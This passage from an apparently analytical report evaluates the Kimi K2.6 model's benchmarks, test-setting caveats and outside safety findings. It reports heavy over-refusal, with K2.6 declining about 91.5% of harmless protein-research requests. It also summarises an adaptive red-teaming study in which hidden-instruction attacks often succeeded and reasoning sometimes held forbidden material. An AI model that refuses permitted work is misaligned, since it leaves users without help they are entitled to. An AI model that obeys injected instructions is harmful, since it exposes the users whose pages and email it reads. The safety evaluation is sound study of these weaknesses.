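| HMMT, February 2026 | Competition mathematics | 92.7 | 87.1 | 97.7 | 96.2 | 94.7 |
| MMMU-Pro | University questions about images | 79.4 | 78.5 | 81.2 | 73.9 | 83.0* |

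K2.6 did best against its rivals when it could use tools. In the full table, it beat all three rivals on SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and the research test DeepSearchQA. It came last of the four models on four of the five reasoning and knowledge tests without tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was nearly ten points behind Gemini without tools but 2.6 points ahead with them.

Small leads in this table don't mean much, because other companies reported most of the rivals' scores, using their own prompts and agent software. K2.6's 0.9-point lead over GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro is about seven tasks out of 731, which a difference in software could easily account for.

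The table was also nearly out of date when Moonshot published it. Claude Opus 4.7 came out four days before K2.6, and GPT-5.5 three days after, according to Epoch AI's model database. Moonshot compared K2.6 with Opus 4.6, even though it took some of its DeepSearchQA scores from Anthropic's document on Opus 4.7.

### What improved since K2.5

K2.6 gained the most points on agent tests. Its scores on Toolathlon, MCPMark, APEX-Agents and Terminal-Bench rose by 16 to 26 points, compared with 2.9 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.9 on MMMU-Pro.

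Point gains can be misleading, because a model that already scores 87.6 can gain at most 12.4. The table below therefore also shows each gain as a percentage of the maximum possible gain. On GPQA-Diamond, K2.6 gained 2.9 of a possible 12.4 points, or 23%. The medians cover every test in Moonshot's table except the agent-swarm run of BrowseComp. Where Moonshot scored the same run in two ways, the medians use the stricter score.

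| Group | Tests | Median gain in points | Median share of the remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and search | 9 | 9.8 | 27% |
| Programming | 7 | 4.6 | 15% |
| Reasoning and knowledge, without tools | 5 | 4.2 | 23% |
| Images, without Python | 4 | 3.1 | 9% |
| Images, with Python | 5 | 8.2 | 47% |

The gains in tool use still stand out, especially on the image tests, but the programming gains as a whole do not. The Terminal-Bench score rose a lot and the SWE-Bench Pro score rose by 7.9 points, while scores on the other five programming tests rose by 3.4 to 5.9 points, about as much as those on the reasoning tests.

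K2.6 is also more consistent than K2.5. Claw Eval, a test of personal agents, gives the model three attempts at each task. K2.6 succeeded at least once on 80.9% of tasks, up from 75.4% for K2.5. It succeeded all three times on 62.3%, up from 52.3%, and this stricter figure matters more for an agent that works unattended. Opus 4.6 succeeded all three times on 70.4% of tasks.

The architecture is the same, so the gains must come from different weights, longer reasoning or changes in how Moonshot ran the tests. If different weights were the main cause, the pattern supports the earlier inference from the image tests that Moonshot added training on tasks with tools. Another long pre-training run should also have taught the model more facts, but there is little sign of that.

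But Moonshot's table is a poor test of factual knowledge. GPQA-Diamond and MMMU-Pro require reasoning as well as facts, and the table omits MMLU-Pro, a broader test on which K2.5 had scored 87.1. K2.6 might contain considerably more factual knowledge than K2.5 without this showing in the table. An extra round of mid-training on examples of agents at work could also produce similar scores to reinforcement learning, so readers can't tell from the table which of the two was responsible.

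K2.6's gain in mathematics could also come from training on the HMMT problems, which date from February 2026, after K2.5 came out but before K2.6 did. There is no evidence that K2.6 trained on them, and the 5.6-point gain is only about two problems.

### Differences in the test settings

The 16-point gain on Terminal-Bench is probably the least fair comparison in the table. The K2.5 model card lists the same score of 50.8 for K2.5, but says Moonshot ran the test with thinking turned off because its way of handling earlier reasoning didn't work with the test's agent program. Moonshot ran K2.6 with thinking on and kept the reasoning from all earlier turns. The K2.6 footnotes contradict the older card by describing the K2.5 results as thinking-mode scores. Some of the gain may therefore come from turning thinking on, and only a rerun of K2.5 with K2.6's settings would show how much.

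The 8.1-point gain on WideSearch has a similar problem, because K2.6 had context management and K2.5 didn't.

For the SWE-Bench tests, Moonshot used an in-house framework adapted from SWE-agent, an open-source agent program. It gives the model a command line and a few tools for viewing and editing files. The choice of framework matters most in comparisons with rivals, but it could also affect the comparison with K2.5. If Moonshot trained K2.6 on many programming tasks in the same framework, part of the gain may not carry over to other software. In the model card, Moonshot recommends Kimi Code, its own agent program, as the one that works best with K2.6.

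Moonshot also changed the sampling settings, testing K2.6 with top-p at 1.0, which allows any token to be sampled, however unlikely. It tested K2.5 at 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens, and it recommends 0.95 to users in the K2.6 model card. The difference probably has only a small effect. Moonshot averaged its coding scores over ten runs, which removes most of the luck in individual attempts but not the uncertainty from having only 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench.

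K2.6 also reasons at greater length than K2.5. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that K2.6 used significantly more tokens on its tests. Longer reasoning often raises scores, but it also makes answers slower and more expensive. Part of K2.6's improvement therefore comes from more computation per answer, though this isn't a flaw in the tests, because training may have taught K2.6 to use the extra tokens well.

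How a tester sets up a benchmark can change a model's score more than the upgrade from K2.5 to K2.6 does. Artificial Analysis measured K2.5 at 75% on MMMU-Pro, while Moonshot reported 78.5%. That 3.5-point gap is almost four times K2.6's gain over K2.5 on the test.

### Three demonstrations chosen by Moonshot

Moonshot picked its two long programming runs and its five-day operations agent as showcases and doesn't say how many other jobs it tried. If K2.6 succeeded at only one in ten such jobs, a company that tried 20 would still have an 88% chance of at least one success.

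In the Zig run, K2.6 made a small language model run nearly 13 times faster over 14 rounds of changes, starting from its own slow early version. Moonshot also reports that the final program was about 20% faster than LM Studio, a popular program for running models on personal computers. The second comparison is more informative because it is against existing software, and a 20% gain is still impressive for an agent working in an uncommon programming language.

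In the exchange-core run, K2.6 tried 12 strategies in over 1,000 tool calls on an eight-year-old trading engine. It analyzed profiles of the program's time and memory use, then cut the number of main processing threads from six to three. One throughput measure rose from 0.43 to 1.24 million transactions per second and another from 1.23 to 2.86 million.

Fewer threads can be faster when threads compete for the same processor cores, so part of this gain may depend on the machine. Moonshot describes the original engine as already close to its performance limits, which is hard to reconcile with nearly tripling its speed. Moonshot also doesn't explain in the post how it checked that the faster engine still matched orders correctly, and correctness matters more than speed in a financial exchange.

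The agent that ran for five days handled incidents for Moonshot's reinforcement learning infrastructure team, from the first alert to the fix. Moonshot published an anonymised work log but didn't say how many incidents there were, how many fixes failed or how often an engineer stepped in, so readers can't judge how difficult the five days were.

Moonshot also built private tests for this kind of work, Kimi Code Bench for programming and Claw Bench for background agents. It reports clear improvements over K2.5 on both. Outsiders can't run either test, so the results add little to the public scores.

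### Outside measurements of ability

K2.6 scored 54 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. On release day it ranked fourth, behind models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that all scored 57, and ahead of every other open-weight model. Ten days later, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), it shared the open-weight lead with Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.5 had raised the top score to 60. The gap was widest on hard reasoning and agentic coding.

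The best outside support for K2.6's gains in tool use comes from GDPval-AA, a test of office work such as preparing presentations and analyses. Artificial Analysis runs every model in the same agent software, not Moonshot's, and scores the work on an Elo scale. K2.6 scored 1,520 and K2.5 scored 1,309. On the usual Elo scale, a 211-point lead means K2.6 would win about 77% of comparisons between the two. Because both models used the same software, test settings alone can't explain the improvement.

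K2.6 also guesses less often than K2.5. Artificial Analysis measures a hallucination rate: of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the share it answers wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The rate fell from 65% for K2.5 to 39% for K2.6, close to Opus 4.7's 36%. K2's training rubrics penalised expressions of doubt, and Moonshot may since have changed how it rewards uncertainty. This is a guess, but it fits the other signs of new post-training.

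The longer reasoning makes K2.6 slow to respond. Artificial Analysis measured a 98-second wait before the answer began in thinking mode, compared with a median of 16 seconds for open models of similar size. In instant mode, the wait was about six seconds.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Released | Score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
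| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.1 | 153.4–164.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.3 | 152.4–163.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.5 | 150.8–161.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 146.4–157.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 |

K2.6 scored between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which puts it roughly five to eight months behind the leading closed models. The ranges overlap a lot, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain.

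K2.6 scored 3.4 points higher than K2.5, which came out 12 weeks earlier. According to Epoch AI, the best score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, which comes to 3.2 points in 12 weeks. Moonshot was keeping pace with the leaders on this measure but not catching up.

K2.6 compares less well with its rivals on both indexes than in Moonshot's own table, where it looks about level with them. The main reason is probably the choice of tests. More than a third of the rows in Moonshot's table are agent and search tests, K2.6's strongest area.

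### What outsiders found about safety

Moonshot published no safety tests with K2.6. The model card has no safety section, and the launch post mentions safety only to claim "enhanced safety awareness" during long research tasks, without figures. Outsiders have done some safety testing, measuring how often K2.6 refuses requests and whether it can withstand attacks.

K2.6 rarely refuses requests in ordinary conversation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes another open-weight model, reports a test on 100,000 real English prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. K2.6 refused 2.6%, about the same as Beam (2.3%) and Kimi K3 (2.4%). The collection had already been filtered to remove toxic prompts, so most refusals were probably unnecessary, though some harmful requests may have remained.

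*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests for help with protein research. The requests came in sets of three, with the same kind of task but different proteins: a harmless human one, one from a dangerous germ, and one from the most tightly controlled germs and toxins. Each model responded to every request five times.

| Model | Refused, harmless | Refused, dangerous germ | Refused, most controlled | Difference between last and first |
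|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 23.4 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 1.3 points |

K2.6 refused more than any other model and hardly distinguished between harmless and risky requests, which made it nearly useless to a biologist in this set-up. It also refused all 75 attempts at a separate set of clearly harmful requests, as a safe model should, but a model that refuses nearly everything in a field will pass that test whether or not it can identify harmful requests.

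The refusals may not have come from the model itself. Weidener and colleagues used public APIs, where a host may block a request before it reaches the model or replace the answer afterwards. They warn about this for Anthropic's models, whose refusals looked like a few standard templates, and it could also be true of K2.6. A filter that reacts to any mention of protein design would produce much the same result. Running the prompts on the downloaded weights would show whether the model itself refuses. This also matters for misuse, because anyone who downloads the weights can run K2.6 without the host's filters.

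K2.6 looks less safe when an attacker can adapt. *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) compares these three open-weight models with Claude Opus 4.8. The cloud provider Ubicloud commissioned the study from the security company Superagent, which ran standard safety benchmarks, then had another AI model look for weaknesses and change its approach when an attack failed. Both columns below show averages over five areas, and higher scores are safer.

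| Model | Standard benchmarks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.0 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.8 | 58.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 93.6 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.9 | 35.3 |

K2.6 was almost level with Opus 4.8 on the standard benchmarks, but adaptive attacks succeeded in 27 of 64 attempts against K2.6, compared with 6 of 60 against Opus 4.8. K2.6 was strongest at staying faithful to a source document, where 1 of 13 attacks succeeded. It was weakest at resisting instructions hidden in outside material, where 9 of 15 succeeded, which is a serious weakness for an agent that reads web pages and email.

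The scores for individual areas are very rough, because each rests on only 12 to 15 attempts. The overall gap between K2.6 and Opus 4.8 is too large to be chance. However, the attacking model chose different attacks for each target, so the two didn't face the same test. In some of the open models' failures, the visible answer was safe but the reasoning contained the forbidden material, so developers who show or store K2.6's reasoning should check it too.

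Superagent suggests that much of the gap comes from protective software around Claude, which the open models mostly lacked, but it didn't test this. Moonshot's API did have some protection and blocked three of the standard benchmark prompts before they reached K2.6. Superagent excluded these from the scores.

Government testers have examined the models before and after K2.6 but don't appear to have published a test of K2.6. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found it heavily censored in Chinese but not much in English. K2 Thinking wrote some of the answers that Moonshot used to fine-tune K2.5, so K2.5 and K2.6 may have inherited the censorship. Nobody seems to have measured this in either model, and the refusal rate on Chinese prompts can't be inferred from the low rate on English ones.

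In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested K3's hacking ability in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reported that K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and 28.5 for the leading US models. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with offensive tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

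K3 is a much larger model, so its results are weak evidence of K2.6's hacking ability. The agencies called GLM-5.2 the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June. If they considered K2.6, they judged it weaker than GLM-5.2 and therefore well behind K3. It is unknown whether K2.6 would refuse hacking tasks more often than K3.

### Where K2.6 stands in late 2026

K2.6 led the open-weight models for less than two months. CAISI judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released on 16 June. Moonshot had released K2.7 Code four days earlier, and it scored 11 points higher than K2.6 on the company's in-house programming test.

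K3 then moved Moonshot much closer to the leading closed models. In July, Artificial Analysis ranked it third on its Intelligence Index, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A newer version of the office-work test shows how far K2.6 had fallen behind by then:

| Model | GDPval-AA v2 score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,760 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,668 |
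| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,600 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1,514 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,494 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1,190 |

On the usual Elo scale, K3 would win about 94% of comparisons with K2.6. K2.6's 1,190 here and its 1,520 in April come from different versions of the test, so the drop doesn't mean the model got worse. Doubleword lists its Intelligence Index score as 27, half the April figure, but that index was also revised, so this drop doesn't mean the model got worse either. K3.1 Pro has since widened the gap within the Kimi line.

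K2.6 now trails the best closed models by a very wide margin. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Epoch later reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The record is 22 points above K2.6's score, a gap as large as the one between K2.6 and the weaker November 2024 version of GPT-4o.

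Hosts have started to drop K2.6. Doubleword retired it on 30 October and recommends GLM 5.3 instead, or K3 for customers who want to stay with Kimi. Artificial Analysis marks K2.6 as deprecated and tests it less often, though it still lists ten companies that offer the model. The main remaining reason to choose K2.6 over K3 is its smaller size, since it fits on one eight-chip server and Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for K3.
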